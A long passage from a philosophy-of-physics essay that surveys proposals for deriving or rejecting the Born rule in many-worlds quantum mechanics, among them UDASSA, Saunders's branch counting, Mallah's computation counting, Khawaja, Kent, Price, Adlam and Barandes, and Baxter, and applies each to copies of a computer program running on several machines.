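When the amplitudes are unequal, the weights depend on the code. For ten measurements with amplitudes √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, a code that uses one bit per result gives every sequence ten bits and a weight of 1/1,024, which is the counting rule. To match the Born rule, the code must use about 5.85 bits for ten ups and about 15.85 bits for ten downs. For long sequences, there are codes that come very close to this, but there are also codes that fit any other set of weights.

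UDASSA therefore also needs the claim that the simplest way to pick out a branch is by squared amplitude. A rule that used the plain size of the amplitudes would give "up" a share of about 0.59 instead of 0.67. As a quantum state evolves, the total of the squares stays the same, whereas the total of the plain sizes generally changes, so a program that used plain sizes would have to keep rescaling them. This is some reason to think the squares are simpler, but it doesn't exclude the other rule. A supporter can treat squared amplitude as one more law of nature that we accept because it is simple and fits the laboratory results. This is reasonable, but then the argument from description length no longer derives the Born rule.

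Even with the right code, the match isn't exact. A run of a thousand ups, with equal amplitudes for up and down, has a branch weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but a short program can specify it by repeating "up" a thousand times. Very regular sequences therefore get more weight than the Born rule gives them. One reply is that a program needs extra instructions to switch to a regular sequence after a long irregular one. This keeps the discrepancy small for short runs of ups, but for a long enough run, those instructions are still shorter than a list of the results.

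The coding matters even more for machines. Suppose the program runs on eight equal machines in a hall. We can locate a copy by its place in a numbered list of the eight, which takes three bits, or by its position in the hall. If we divide the hall into 1,024 cells and each machine fills one cell, a position takes ten bits. The two codes agree that the eight copies have equal weight, but they disagree about what happens when the machines change:

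| In the hall | Weight by place in a list | Weight by position |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Two machines | 1/2 each, 1 in total | 1/1,024 each, 1/512 in total |
| Eight machines | 1/8 each, 1 in total | 1/1,024 each, 1/128 in total |
| One machine that fills two cells | 1 | 1/512 |

With the list, the copies share a fixed total, as branches do, and thickness has no effect. With the positions, each new copy adds to the total. A machine with two cells has two addresses, so it counts double, which is the hardware rule. Finney holds that exact copies add measure, which fits the positions better than the list. In the coin-toss case with thin computers, the list gives tails a probability of 1/2 and the positions give it 2/3.

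The list gives equal weights only if we know how long it is. A code for lists of any length must give some places shorter addresses than others. One standard code uses one bit for the number 1, three bits each for 2 and 3, and five bits each for 4 to 7. The first machine then has half of all the weight, and the second has only 1/8. Unequal weights are useful in an infinite universe, because equal weights for infinitely many copies can't add up to 1. But in a hall with eight machines, they give a large advantage to whichever machine the operator listed first. If we locate copies by position instead, a copy next to an easily described landmark might gain in the same way.

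UDASSA is supposed to limit this arbitrariness, because changing the general-purpose computer changes every measure by at most a constant factor. But if two computers' languages differ by 100 bits, that factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This hardly matters to someone comparing theories with unlimited evidence, but it matters a great deal to a program deciding whether to favour its successor in the blue room or the one in the green room, because a single bit doubles a successor's weight.

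The theory's own supporters have found other faults. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) reports Dai's worry that the universal distribution gives probability zero to any process that no computer could carry out, even though we can't rule such processes out. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) regarded the theory as flawed but useful as a step toward a more general account of rationality. The theory is also incomplete for an agent that has to plan, because it weights moments of experience without connecting any later moment to an earlier one. The program at noon can't use it to tell which moments will be its own future.

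### Albert's fatness rule

David Albert jokingly proposed that an agent give more weight to branches on which her successors are fatter. Applied to copies instead of branches, this is the hardware rule, and the idea suits machines better. Under Albert's rule, Alice multiplies each branch weight by her mass on that branch and rescales the results to add up to 1. If her amplitudes are equal and she will weigh 90 kilograms on the "up" branch and 60 on the "down" branch, she gives "up" 3/5 and "down" 2/5. The mock justification is that there is more of her on the "up" branch.

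One objection is that Alice just likes being fat, in which case her fatness belongs in the reward. In *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007), a record of a conference session, Albert replies with a test that doesn't involve branching. Alice is offered two buttons, one that will certainly make her fat and one that will certainly make her thin. If she is indifferent, she doesn't want to be fat, and fatness enters her decisions only as a weight. David Papineau, commenting on the talk, distinguished two kinds of caring: wanting, which is largely up to us, and the kind that plays the role of expectation, which is supposed to respond to features of the world. He left open whether anyone could rationally expect the fat future more, but he suspected that Albert was right and that Deutsch and Wallace's proof doesn't rule it out.

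Wallace replies that the rule puts Alice in conflict with her successors. Before branching, she wants the successors with good outcomes to gain weight and those with bad outcomes to lose it, but none of them cares about dieting. She would therefore have reason to hire minders to make them comply.

The same happens to a program that follows the hardware rule. Suppose it will have two successors, each on a one-kilogram machine, and one successor will receive £60. At noon this prospect is worth £30. If a technician later adds a second kilogram of circuitry to the winner's machine, the winner's share rises to 2/3 and the prospect's value to £40. If he also removes half of the loser's circuitry, the share rises to 4/5 and the value to £48. The winner has £60 in every case and neither successor notices any difference, yet before the copying the program would pay up to £18 to have the work done.

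Branch weight doesn't give Alice this opportunity. The Schrödinger equation keeps the sum of the squared amplitudes constant, and because it is linear, it does so for each branch separately. Her successors therefore can't change their branch weight by anything like dieting, so she has nothing to pay them for.

Description length is as easy to tamper with as thickness. A technician can enlarge a machine or move it next to a landmark if the code uses positions, or renumber the machines if it uses a list of unlimited length. Bostrom's fractions would have the same problem if the program used them for planning, since better logic gates would increase the winner's share. But Bostrom proposes them as amounts of experience, and it isn't odd that a technician can change such an amount.

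That suggests one reply for the hardware rule. If thickness measures how much experience there is, the winner has a reason to care about it, because a thicker machine would contain more enjoyment. The program and the winner then agree about the extra circuitry. But a program that reasons this way fails Albert's two-button test, because it treats thickness as part of the reward and would choose to be thick when its life is good and thin when its life is bad. Counting thickness as more experience may be the right way to add up welfare, but it doesn't tell the program what to expect.

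The program could instead fix its successors' weights at the moment of copying, based on the hardware they start on, and ignore any later changes. A description-length theorist can get a similar result with a locator that finds a machine at noon and follows it from then on. If the machine loses a layer, the locator hardly changes. If it divides into two working halves, the locator needs one more bit to specify which half to follow, so each half gets half the weight. Fixing the weights this way removes the incentive to pay technicians later. The weight now behaves like a branch weight because the rule conserves it, but we still need a reason why the hardware at noon should determine it.

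The best reply comes from Wallace's own defence of diachronic consistency. He objects to constant conflict between an agent and its successors, but not to an isolated case such as forcing one copy of oneself to do a dangerous job. Paying a technician to thicken the winner's machine is no stranger than forcing a copy to do that job. A program that its operator copies once and then leaves on the same machines can tolerate one such disagreement. But if it moved between machines of different sizes every few minutes, it would keep wanting to overrule the successors who had to move, and Wallace's argument would apply almost unchanged.

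## The view that branch weight is itself a count

Every view so far takes branch weight as given and concerns whether machines have anything like it. One can also try to derive branch weight by counting equal things. If this works, Alice's 2/3 is the same sort of fact as eight machines out of twelve.

### Branches of equal amplitude

Ordinary branch counting already has a problem in the laboratory, where in practice it ignores a particle's state. Alice's detector can register "up" in a vast number of slightly different ways, and "down" in another vast number. These numbers depend on the detector and its surroundings, but not on the amplitudes, as long as neither amplitude is zero. Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, points out that neither is ever zero in a real spin measurement, because nobody can perfectly align the device that prepares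 a particle with the device that measures it. A particle prepared as "up" therefore always keeps some small amplitude for "down", and counting gives "down" the same share however small that amplitude is.

Saunders wants a count that changes smoothly with the state, and he takes his method from Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases. The positions and velocities of molecules vary continuously, so infinitely many exact arrangements fit any large-scale condition of a gas. In 1877 Boltzmann divided the space of arrangements into small cells of equal volume and counted the cells instead. The number of cells depends on the cell volume, but the ratio of the counts for two conditions hardly does, since halving the volume of every cell doubles both counts.

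To do the same for a quantum state, choose a small amplitude τ, divide the state into branches that all have this amplitude, and count them. Branches that don't interfere are at right angles to each other in the mathematical space of quantum states, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of their amplitudes add up. A group of N such branches therefore has a total weight of Nτ². For Alice's particle this gives

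N(up) × τ² = 2/3 and N(down) × τ² = 1/3, so N(up)/N(down) = 2

If each branch has a weight of 1/300, there are 200 "up" branches and 100 "down" branches. With a weight of 1/3,000,000 there are two million and one million. The unit cancels out of the ratio. If it doesn't fit a whole number of times, there is a rounding error, but the error shrinks with the unit:

| Weight of each branch | Whole "up" branches | Whole "down" branches | Share of "up" |
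|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 1/101 | 67 | 33 | 67% |
| 1/1,001 | 667 | 333 | 66.7% |

At any given moment, the unit can't shrink indefinitely, because very small pieces interfere with each other. But branches keep splitting, and the longer we follow them, the smaller a unit we can use. Saunders gets exact ratios in the limit of infinitely long histories. He can therefore agree with Wallace that there is no true number of branches and still hold that there are true ratios.

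The planning argument also fails to refute his rule. Suppose Alice's particle has equal amplitudes and each branch has a weight of 1/300, so she wins on 150 branches out of 300. An idle measurement by the winner sorts those 150 into two groups of 75. She still wins on half the branches, so the bet is still worth r/2.

### What the equal units assume

Treating branches of equal amplitude as equally probable looks like assuming the Born rule for the easy case and deriving the rest by arithmetic. Saunders grants that this objection has some force. He replies that amplitude determines the structure of the quantum state, and therefore how it branches, which gives amplitude a claim to determine probability that a quantity such as the number of four-leaf clovers on a branch doesn't have.

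That explains why amplitude is natural to make equal, but not why an agent should care equally about the resulting branches. For this, Saunders returns to Deutsch's symmetry argument and Wallace's axioms. He thinks that someone who counts branches can accept all the axioms, including branching indifference, which Wallace defended partly by denying that there is such a thing as the number of branches. Saunders reads this axiom as requiring that Alice not care how a set of branches is divided into visibly different groups if they all carry the same reward. This is easier to accept than Wallace's version, and it closely resembles the program's indifference to whether the operator shows its rewarded machines lights of different colours.

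So the new count doesn't replace the argument from rational choice, but it adds an explanation of laboratory frequencies that doesn't involve agents. Over a long series, Alice finds about two ups for every down because that happens on the overwhelming majority of equal branches.

According to Saunders, Araújo also objected that the squares come from the standard way of measuring the size of a quantum state, and that a measure based on cubes would have led to a cube rule. Saunders answers that only the measure based on squares provides a notion of right angles, which the theory needs to define which branches are separate.

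In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja thinks that reconciling counting with the Born rule is the best hope for defenders of many worlds, but he doubts that Saunders has managed it. Decoherence already divides the state into branches wherever interference is small enough to neglect. "Small enough" is vague, but whatever threshold we choose, the numbers of "up" and "down" branches don't follow the amplitudes. To get equal amplitudes, Saunders has to group the pieces without consistent regard to how much they interfere. Khawaja also asks why a count has to change smoothly as the state changes. For example, whether a state has a definite energy is a legitimate physical question, even though an arbitrarily small change in the state can change the answer.

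I think the complaint about grouping is more serious. Boltzmann used cells only to compare volumes, so it didn't matter what he grouped into one cell. Branches, however, are supposed to be worlds with people in them. If one of Saunders's units contains a thousand decohered branches, it contains a thousand Alices by ordinary counting, but he counts it once. His method is good for comparing amounts of the quantum state, but it is less clear that it counts successors.

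To apply the method to classical copies, we would have to choose which quantity to divide into equal units. The choice hardly matters for twelve machines of the same make, since eight of them make up 2/3 of the total whether we measure circuitry, mass or number of machines. If the machines differ, using equal amounts of circuitry leads to the hardware rule, and using equal numbers of machines leads to the counting rule. A quantum state has a standard measure of size, which the Schrödinger equation conserves, whereas a group of machines can be measured in several ways, and an operator can increase any of these measures by buying more equipment.

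### Counting computations

Jacques Mallah starts with a theory of computation and hopes to derive quantum probabilities from it. In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (Mallah, 2007), he assumes that a conscious experience occurs wherever a physical system carries out the right computation, and he calls each such occurrence an implementation. The amount of an experience is the number of its implementations, and its probability is its share of the total. In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (Mallah, 2008), he gives the example of two identical computer brains and one different one, where the probability of being one of the identical pair is 2/3. The same rule should hold whether the world consists of particles, waves or quantum states, so the Born rule, if correct, must be a special case of it.

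Counting how many times a program runs takes some care even for one machine. Suppose a computer's switches can be set to any whole number from −21 to 21, only the sign matters to the program, and every switch happens to be at 5 or −5. We could describe the machine as running the program by considering only settings of size 5, only those of size 5, 9 or 12, or those on any other list of sizes that includes 5. There are 2²⁰ such lists, more than a million. Mallah doesn't want to say that the program runs a million times, since a being with large switches could then demand as many votes as a whole population.

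He therefore counts only independent implementations. On one version of this test, two implementations are independent if someone could have started them in different states. The lists fail this test because they all describe the same switches. The test resembles Bostrom's use of insulation to decide when one computer becomes two, and it usually gives one implementation per machine, whatever the hardware.

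Wallace would object that nothing of this kind can be counted in a quantum state. In an earlier version of his proof, he considered every way two bets might differ. Any difference the agent cares about belongs in the reward, and she can erase the rest. He excluded differences in the number of branches because that number is undefined. This leaves only differences in branch weight, so her preferences must follow the weights.

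This argument works by elimination, and Mallah finds three gaps in it. First, Wallace's list leaves out other candidates, such as Albert's fatness rule. Second, if probabilities require something countable and nothing is countable, one might conclude that the theory has no probabilities, or even that a quantum state by itself contains no observers. Third, Wallace has shown only that decohered branches can't be counted, so there might still be a definite count of implementations.

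The last gap matters most here, but Mallah admits that it isn't clear how to count implementations properly, so he can't yet fill it. These points also don't refute Wallace's later proof, which works from axioms rather than by elimination. Mallah objects to that proof with the example of Bob, who can either inherit $1 million or split into two copies who inherit $500,000 each. Bob would rather have $1 million than $500,000, but he may reasonably prefer to split because there would then be two of him.

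Mallah presents this as a counterexample to diachronic consistency. It seems to me that Bob instead violates branching indifference, the axiom that two successors with $500,000 each are no better than one. Either way, the example shows that on Mallah's view an extra copy with a good life is an extra good, and Bob should consider both how many successors he has and what share of them gets each reward. The total can change over time, just as the number of living people can.

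### From computations to the Born rule

The same count could easily give the wrong weights for branches. A program on a branch with a tiny amplitude runs exactly like one on a branch with a large amplitude, so the number of implementations may not depend on amplitude. Mallah thinks that if the correct count doesn't yield the Born rule, we will need either new physics or a different philosophy of mind.

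One of Mallah's proposals applies if a quantum state contains infinitely many independent implementations. To compare two infinite numbers, we have to stop dividing at some piece size and then see how the ratio changes as the pieces get smaller. Mallah suggests stopping at pieces of equal amplitude ε. A component with amplitude a then contains about |a|²/ε² pieces, which is the same arithmetic Saunders uses. Mallah concedes that he might be accused of choosing this stopping point because it gives the Born rule. He claims only that a count of implementations could agree with the rule, not that it has to.

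His other, more ambitious proposal assumes that faint random waves fill the whole space of possible configurations. A computation can then run only where its wave stands out from this noise. A weak wave can still stand out if we pool many neighbouring regions, because the signal grows in proportion to the volume, while the noise grows only as the square root of the volume. A wave with half the amplitude needs four times the volume for each run, so a given space holds a quarter as many runs. The number of implementations is therefore proportional to squared amplitude, without anyone having to choose equal units.

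The noise has to be uniform, and it is hard to find a source for it. It might come from the stray edges of other branches, but then it wouldn't be uniform. Suppose Alice launches a rocket when the result is "up" and does nothing when it is "down". The "up" branch then has fewer similar branches near it, so it has less noise and supports more implementations. Planning to launch the rocket therefore makes "up" more probable. Mallah calls this the Rocket Problem, and tentatively concludes that the version with noise from other branches fails. Uniform noise left over from the beginning of the universe would avoid the problem. But *Is the Born Rule Anthropically Determined?* (2014) objects that there is no independent reason to believe in such noise, and Mallah himself calls it an appeal to unknown physics. He also has to assume that the noise doesn't produce too many observers by accident.

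The idea of noise draws partly on Robin Hanson's theory of "mangled worlds", which also gives every world the same weight. Decoherence never removes interference completely, and Hanson proposes that large worlds disrupt worlds whose amplitude falls below some threshold. Many microscopic collisions split each world into pieces of very unequal amplitude. If the threshold is in the right range and is the same everywhere, the number of pieces that stay above it is proportional to the square of the original world's amplitude. Mallah doubts that the threshold is uniform. He also doubts that worlds which differ on a large scale can affect each other enough, since a world with a dead cat would have to become one with a living cat through quantum tunnelling, which is extremely unlikely.

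Neither mechanism gives a reason to weight one classical copy more than another. Two machines side by side are on the same branch and face the same noise or the same threshold. If they run the same program, each counts once, and a third machine would add one to the count.

### Counting at the moment of observation

Khawaja keeps the branches that decoherence provides and gives up the Born rule. Under his rule, Indexed Branch-Counting, Alice counts the branches compatible with her evidence at the time she observes a result. If there are n such branches and m of them show "up", her credence in "up" should be m/n.

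Pretend again that branches have a definite number, and suppose that a second measurement takes place only if the first result is "up". If Alice looks at the first result immediately, there are two branches, and her credence in "up" should be 1/2. If she waits until after the second measurement, two of the three branches have "up" as the first result, so her credence should be 2/3. Wallace treats this sort of change as a contradiction. Khawaja replies that the two situations differ in when Alice gets her evidence, and that once she has looked, further branching can't affect her accuracy. His rule does give a single credence for each observation, but Alice can change that credence by choosing when to look.

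He offers two arguments for the rule. One assumes that a credence should be as close to the truth as possible. If Alice's credence in "up" is x, her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² on a branch where the result is "up" and x² on a branch where it is "down". With two "up" branches and one "down" branch, the total is

2(1 − x)² + x²

This is 0.75 when x is 1/2 and reaches its minimum of about 0.67 when x is 2/3. The calculation counts branches equally, so in general the best credence is the share of branches with the result. If we weight the branches by squared amplitude, the best credence is the branch weight instead.

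Khawaja defends equal addition by pointing out that Alice's successor on a low-weight branch has a complete brain and is no less disappointed when her prediction fails. Vaidman has suggested that squared amplitude measures how much a branch exists, but even he says that a neutron with a tiny measure of existence moves exactly as it would with a measure of 1. Khawaja finds it extreme to require Alice to let millions of low-weight successors suffer unbearable pain for the sake of a handful with high weight. That is a strong reason to count their pain equally in a moral total, but a weaker reason for equal expectations, because how much a successor matters is a different question from how far Alice should expect to be that successor.

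The other argument uses exchangeability, the principle that rearranging events shouldn't change their probability if the frequencies stay the same. If Alice and two other observers are on three branches, one on each, there are six possible arrangements. Khawaja gives these equal probability because they all have the same number of observers seeing each result. Alice is on any given branch in two of the six, so her credence in being there is 1/3. He compares this with learning that half of the next ten rolls of a die will be threes. The probability you assign to a three on the next roll should then be 1/2, even if the die is symmetrical.

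A defender of the Born rule can reject the first step. Moving Alice from a branch of weight 2/3 to one of weight 1/6 leaves the frequencies the same but changes the weight of her branch, so anyone who calls the two arrangements equally probable has already denied that weight matters. Khawaja fairly replies to such complaints that Wallace's side also needs special axioms, and that exchangeability has a longer history in probability theory than any of them.

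Khawaja doesn't think that the lack of a definite branch number rescues the Born rule either. Physicists use probabilities that depend on the early universe having had "low entropy". That description is vague, but nobody concludes that the probabilities can't guide belief. If the share of "up" branches is between 0.4 and 0.6 on every reasonable way of counting, Alice could have an imprecise credence covering that range. Alternatively, each way of counting could determine a precise credence, and it would be indeterminate which one she ought to have. On either approach, her credences wouldn't in general match the branch weights. This shows that vagueness doesn't make counting meaningless, but Khawaja doesn't show that the range is narrow. If different ways of counting gave shares from nearly 0 to nearly 1, branch counting would barely constrain Alice's credence.

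For Alice's original particle, the rule gives whatever share the detector's workings happen to produce, and there is no reason to expect that share to be 2/3. Khawaja argues that if many worlds were true, a rational agent could follow a rule that conflicts with the laboratory results. He concludes that this counts against the many-worlds interpretation, not that physicists should bet against the Born rule.

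Applying the same reasoning to machines doesn't require giving up a successful physical theory. Copies of a program have no amplitudes to ignore, and their number is usually clear, so both arguments support equal credence for copies with the same evidence. Under this rule, credences also depend on when the operator makes the copies. Suppose he starts two copies at noon, and at one o'clock one copy's camera will show a blue room and the other's a green room. If he duplicates the blue-room copy at 12:30, each copy should have a credence of 2/3 in seeing blue, but if he waits until 1:30, it should be 1/2.

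## The view that branch weight gives no guidance even for branches

Khawaja gives up the Born rule but still thinks there is a correct way for Alice to divide her credence among branches. Other critics deny that the physics of branching gives her any reason to weight her successors one way rather than another. If they are right, Deutsch and Wallace's argument fails even for branches, so its conclusion can't be extended to copies of a program.

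### Kent's numbered universes

In *One world versus many*, Adrian Kent makes this case with the kind of simulated world that Araújo borrowed from him. Each press of a button replaces a universe with N new ones, which advanced beings might run as computer simulations. The new universes all have the same state as the old one, including people's memories, except that a machine has added a different number from 0 to N − 1 to its tape in each.

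People bet on the next number. Anyone who places a bet will be gone before the number appears, so a bet divides goods among successors. Some people wrongly come to believe that a law of nature attaches a weight to each number. Kent stresses that their error doesn't make the weights equal, because there is no fact about the weights at all. The new universes may run on different hardware, provided the differences don't supply a natural set of weights.

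Suppose the machine writes only 0 or 1, and people press the button a thousand times. They try to learn the weights from the frequencies they see, using a method that Hilary Greaves and Wayne Myrvold proposed for testing many-worlds theories. Those who have seen 700 zeros conclude that 0 has a weight of about 0.7. They know that people in other universes have seen other totals, but the weights they have adopted give the universes with between 650 and 750 zeros more than 99.9 per cent of the total importance. They therefore think that the results in nearly all the universes that matter support their theory. People who have seen 300 zeros reason in the same way and arrive at 0.3. Each group wrongly thinks it has confirmed its own theory.

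This is worse than the mistake someone might make in a single universe without laws. If she sees 700 zeros and adopts a probability of 0.7, the number may not correspond to any underlying fact, but she has at least described all the results that exist. In Kent's multiverse, each group adopts a measure that favours its own results over others that it knows are equally real.

In another version, the beings write a number in the sky of each new universe, p if the tape shows 0 and 1 − p if it shows 1. These numbers have the mathematical form of branch weights, but they give nobody a reason to bet one way or another. Kent thinks the same could be true of the weights in quantum mechanics.

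Even a weight that ought to affect planning might not explain what people observe. Suppose the beings make one universe for each number, but everyone's feelings become three times as intense when the tape shows 0. That is a reason to care three times as much about the successor who sees 0. But after twenty presses, only about 2 per cent of the universes have fifteen or more zeros. In Kent's version, with three simulations of 0 for each one of 1, the ratio of care is also 3 to 1, but about 62 per cent of the universes have at least fifteen zeros. Deutsch and Wallace's theorem is about how much to care, but to explain why laboratories find two ups for every down, an Everettian needs a weight that also indicates which results to expect.

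A defender could postulate that low-weight branches don't matter when we test the theory. Kent compares this to a scientist who postulates that only people who agree with her matter, consults them, and announces that they have confirmed her theory. The most charitable repair he can find is to suppose that every branch is realized many times, in proportion to its weight, but he finds that picture hard to take seriously.

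Kent thinks a single-world theory can avoid the problem by replacing probability with compressibility. On his proposal, calling a coin fair means that no description of the results is much shorter than a full list. If 990 of 1,000 tosses land heads, fewer than 100 bits can specify the sequence, so the coin isn't fair. An Everettian can't apply this test to the whole multiverse, because every sequence occurs there. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that Kent's substitute for probability has conceptual problems, and that his worries about many worlds also apply to single-world theories. Even if they are right, the people with the tape have no weights to discover.

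### Which of Wallace's axioms fail

Kent's universes are in effect classical copies, except that they can't affect each other. Wallace's axiom of branching availability fails for them, because the button creates N universes without weights. Wallace therefore can't divide a weight of 2/3 into two weights of 1/3 in his proof. His continuity axioms also lose much of their content, because there are no weights to change by small amounts.

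Wallace's axioms about preference can still apply to a single press. If people can erase the last number on the tape, his erasure argument for his simplest branching tree applies. A bettor should then value 0 and 1 equally, even though no fact makes their weights equal. If she insists that 0 counts for more, she has to reject state supervenience, because her weights depend on a number that no longer appears anywhere. If the universes run on different hardware, she could object instead that the two bets lead to different final states.

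As in that tree, the preference axioms conflict if people press the button again in some universes but not in others. Branching indifference is the natural axiom to give up, because Kent's people can count branches and control branching.

In another of Kent's examples, people can't count the universes. The beings make an unknown number of universes for each outcome and don't reveal how many outcomes there are. But they promise to write a number in every universe, and these numbers add up as branch weights do. People would like to value all the universes equally, but they don't know enough to do so. Betting by the written numbers is the only workable rule on which an outcome's importance doesn't depend on how many universes share it. But the numbers are only bookkeeping, and Kent concludes that a rule isn't rationally compelling just because it is the only workable one.

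Kent's example is a good answer to Wallace's argument that nobody could follow a counting rule in practice, but a weaker one to his claim that there is no definite number of branches, because the beings in the example know exactly how many universes they have made. Wallace himself had doubts about weights on definite branches, and the example doesn't refute his view that quantum branches are different.

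### Fair shares among successors

Even if branch weights mean something, Alice may not want to maximize a weighted average. Huw Price argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that an agent with many successors has to decide how to treat a group fairly. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark. A clinic offers to attach a mirror-image copy of his left leg, with a small risk that he will die or lose his remaining leg. He accepts, then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body in mirror image and give him the copy's only leg. The copy will wake in another ward with no legs.

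Price is much less willing to gain a leg on these terms than by taking a risk himself. Learning that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight doesn't make him more willing.

If Alice maximizes an average, small gains to many successors can outweigh a terrible loss to one. Price suggests that she might instead set a minimum and refuse to let any successor fall below it for the sake of modest gains to others. She might mind inequality less when it comes from good luck, and buy a lottery ticket so that one successor becomes rich while the rest lose a little. Price also questions whether a change that benefits some and harms nobody is always an improvement. A parent could leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair.

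Greaves objects that Alice's successors are all Alice, whereas the children are different people. Price replies that decision theory is about whatever an agent cares about now, whether or not it is her own future. If a man providing for a group of children learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them, rationality doesn't require him to change their shares.

Wallace replies to Price with solution continuity, his axiom that very small changes to acts don't reverse a preference. Suppose Alice ranks acts by how her worst-off successor does. She prefers a holiday for all her successors to no holiday for any of them. If the holiday also comes with a branch of weight one in a billion on which a successor suffers, she prefers no holiday. Her preference would reverse however small the weight of that branch, which violates the axiom.

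Kent considers this a coherent strategy and calls it dogmatic to label it irrational. But it has a practical problem that supports Wallace. Almost any act will lead to disaster on some branch of tiny weight, so nearly all acts have equally bad worst outcomes. In Kent's version, the agent breaks such ties by choosing the act that gives the worst outcome the least weight. She therefore still has to use the weights, and would give up every pleasure to reduce the weight of disaster by a trillionth. Kent answers that an agent who maximizes the average can't ignore tiny branches either. A branch with weight 10⁻²⁵ and utility −10³⁰ lowers the average by 100,000.

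The continuity axiom doesn't exclude milder concerns about fairness. Suppose Alice values an act by taking the weighted average of her successors' payoffs and subtracting half the average gap between them, counting each pair of successors by weight. If an act pays £100 on "up", which has weight 2/3, and nothing on "down", the average payoff is £66.67 and the average gap is £44.44. Subtracting half the gap makes the act worth £44.44 to her, so she would rather give every successor £50. Changing the weights slightly changes this value only slightly, so she satisfies the axiom.

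Alice does violate diachronic consistency. Suppose the amplitudes are equal and her "down" successor will have £100 in any case. Her "up" successor must choose between £60 for certain and a bet that pays £100 with weight 3/4 and nothing otherwise. By Alice's rule, the bet is worth £75 − £18.75 = £56.25, so that successor will take the £60. In advance, though, Alice wants that successor to bet, because she values the plan with the bet at £87.50 − £10.94 = £76.56 and the plan with the £60 at £80 − £10 = £70.

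Alice and her "up" successor disagree only because the successor considers her own future and ignores the successor who has £100. If she still cared about fairness across the whole group, she would agree with Alice. Price objects that Deutsch and Wallace simply assume that agents care about what happens within branches and not about the overall distribution. Continuity is therefore a good answer to the rule about the worst-off successor, but Wallace needs this further assumption to exclude milder rules. The assumption is easier to accept for branches than for copies on two machines, because the copies could share the money, while Alice's successors can do nothing for each other.

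Price also describes a view on which every outcome with non-zero weight has the same kind of claim on Alice, and she doesn't compare them numerically. This view doesn't require a definite number of branches, and an idle measurement doesn't affect it, so it avoids both of Wallace's arguments against counting. A program could take the same attitude toward its successors. But the view gives little guidance when one successor gains and another loses, and Price admits that his suggestions fall well short of a complete policy.

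### Probability without a selection

Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that no version of the many-worlds interpretation can account for the Born rule. They imagine a jar of 100 marbles, of which 43 are red. That fraction isn't a probability of anything until somebody draws a marble, and then the probability depends on how they draw it. They also compare the quantum state to a dartboard, which looks the same after any rotation. We can't infer from this where darts will land unless the players' throws have the same symmetry. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the branches occur and nothing selects one. Adlam and Barandes conclude that symmetries in the quantum state, such as those Sebens and Carroll use, have no bearing on what Alice should expect.

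Adlam and Barandes consider three ways to get the Born rule. One is to add it as an axiom. But the theory's basic laws mention only the universal quantum state, and branches and observers emerge from it through decoherence. They argue that we can't add axioms about emergent things, just as we can't derive tables from chemistry and then stipulate that they are yellow. We could make branches fundamental, but then the theory would lose its main advantage over single-world rivals, which is that it adds nothing to the equations.

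Another way is to deduce the rule. Adlam and Barandes hold that no argument can reach a conclusion about probability from premises that don't mention it. Adding principles of rationality doesn't help, because Alice can ask why she should follow them. Ordinarily we could answer that they make success more probable, but here we are still trying to derive probability. On some branches, agents break every sensible rule and prosper. A bookmaker also can't guarantee that an agent with the wrong credences will lose money, since on some branches something strange happens and the bookmaker fails to collect. We can't dismiss those branches as improbable without assuming what we want to prove.

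The remaining way is to infer the rule from experience. This requires the future to resemble the past, but in the many-worlds interpretation, every sequence of past results is followed by every possible sequence of future results. Alice's records therefore give her no reason to expect one future rather than another.

Adlam and Barandes suggest that similar problems affect self-locating probabilities elsewhere, such as in arguments about the cosmological multiverse and the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. They conclude, more tentatively, that there is probably no way to derive rationally compelling probabilities in these cases either. This would also apply to Dr. Evil and to the program's copies, so a copy that saw green would have no compelling reason to treat this as evidence that most copies saw green.

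However, the sceptics allow that a rule for credences can be meaningful if it helps to achieve a stated goal, and one such goal for copies is to minimise their total error. Suppose an operator will show blue to ninety-nine copies and green to one, and each must state a credence before looking. On Khawaja's measure of inaccuracy, the total error is smallest if each copy gives blue a credence of 0.99. This doesn't require anyone to select a copy, but it does assume that all the copies' errors count equally, which a supporter of the hardware rule would deny. The operator can calculate this total, whereas an equal-weighted total over branches has no definite value. Counting copies may therefore be defensible even if the sceptics are right about branches.

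### Baxter's postulate

*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (Baxter 2026) defends the axiomatic approach. Before measuring her particle, Alice is certain that there will be a record of "up" and a record of "down". But each later Alice will have only one of these. Baxter defines a variable whose value for each later Alice is the record she has. He then postulates that the probability of each value is its branch weight, so "up" has a probability of 2/3.

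He compares this to dealing four shuffled aces to four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a 1/4 probability of getting it. He acknowledges that the players are already distinct before the deal, whereas there is only one Alice before the measurement, but he doesn't think the probability law depends on this difference.

Baxter agrees with Adlam and Barandes that a fraction isn't automatically a probability, and says this is why he needs a postulate. He denies that the postulate also needs a selection process, because even in theories where a physical collapse leaves only one result, physicists still have to postulate that the collapse follows the Born rule. It could have followed any other rule. He also rejects the comparison with yellow tables. A table's colour depends on its underlying physics, so we aren't free to stipulate it, but his postulate changes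 nothing physical and only interprets weights that the quantum state has already fixed.

His answer about learning from experience is the most convincing part. Adlam and Barandes's claim that the vast majority of branches don't show Born-rule regularities assumes that every sequence counts equally. Suppose Alice makes 100 measurements in which "up" has weight 0.9. Fewer than one in a trillion of the possible sequences have 85 to 95 ups, but together these sequences have about 94 per cent of the weight. Alice can also compare theories, because her evidence is that she recorded a particular sequence, not that the sequence exists somewhere. If she records nine ups in ten measurements, her particular sequence is about 40 times as probable under a weight of 0.9 as under 0.5.

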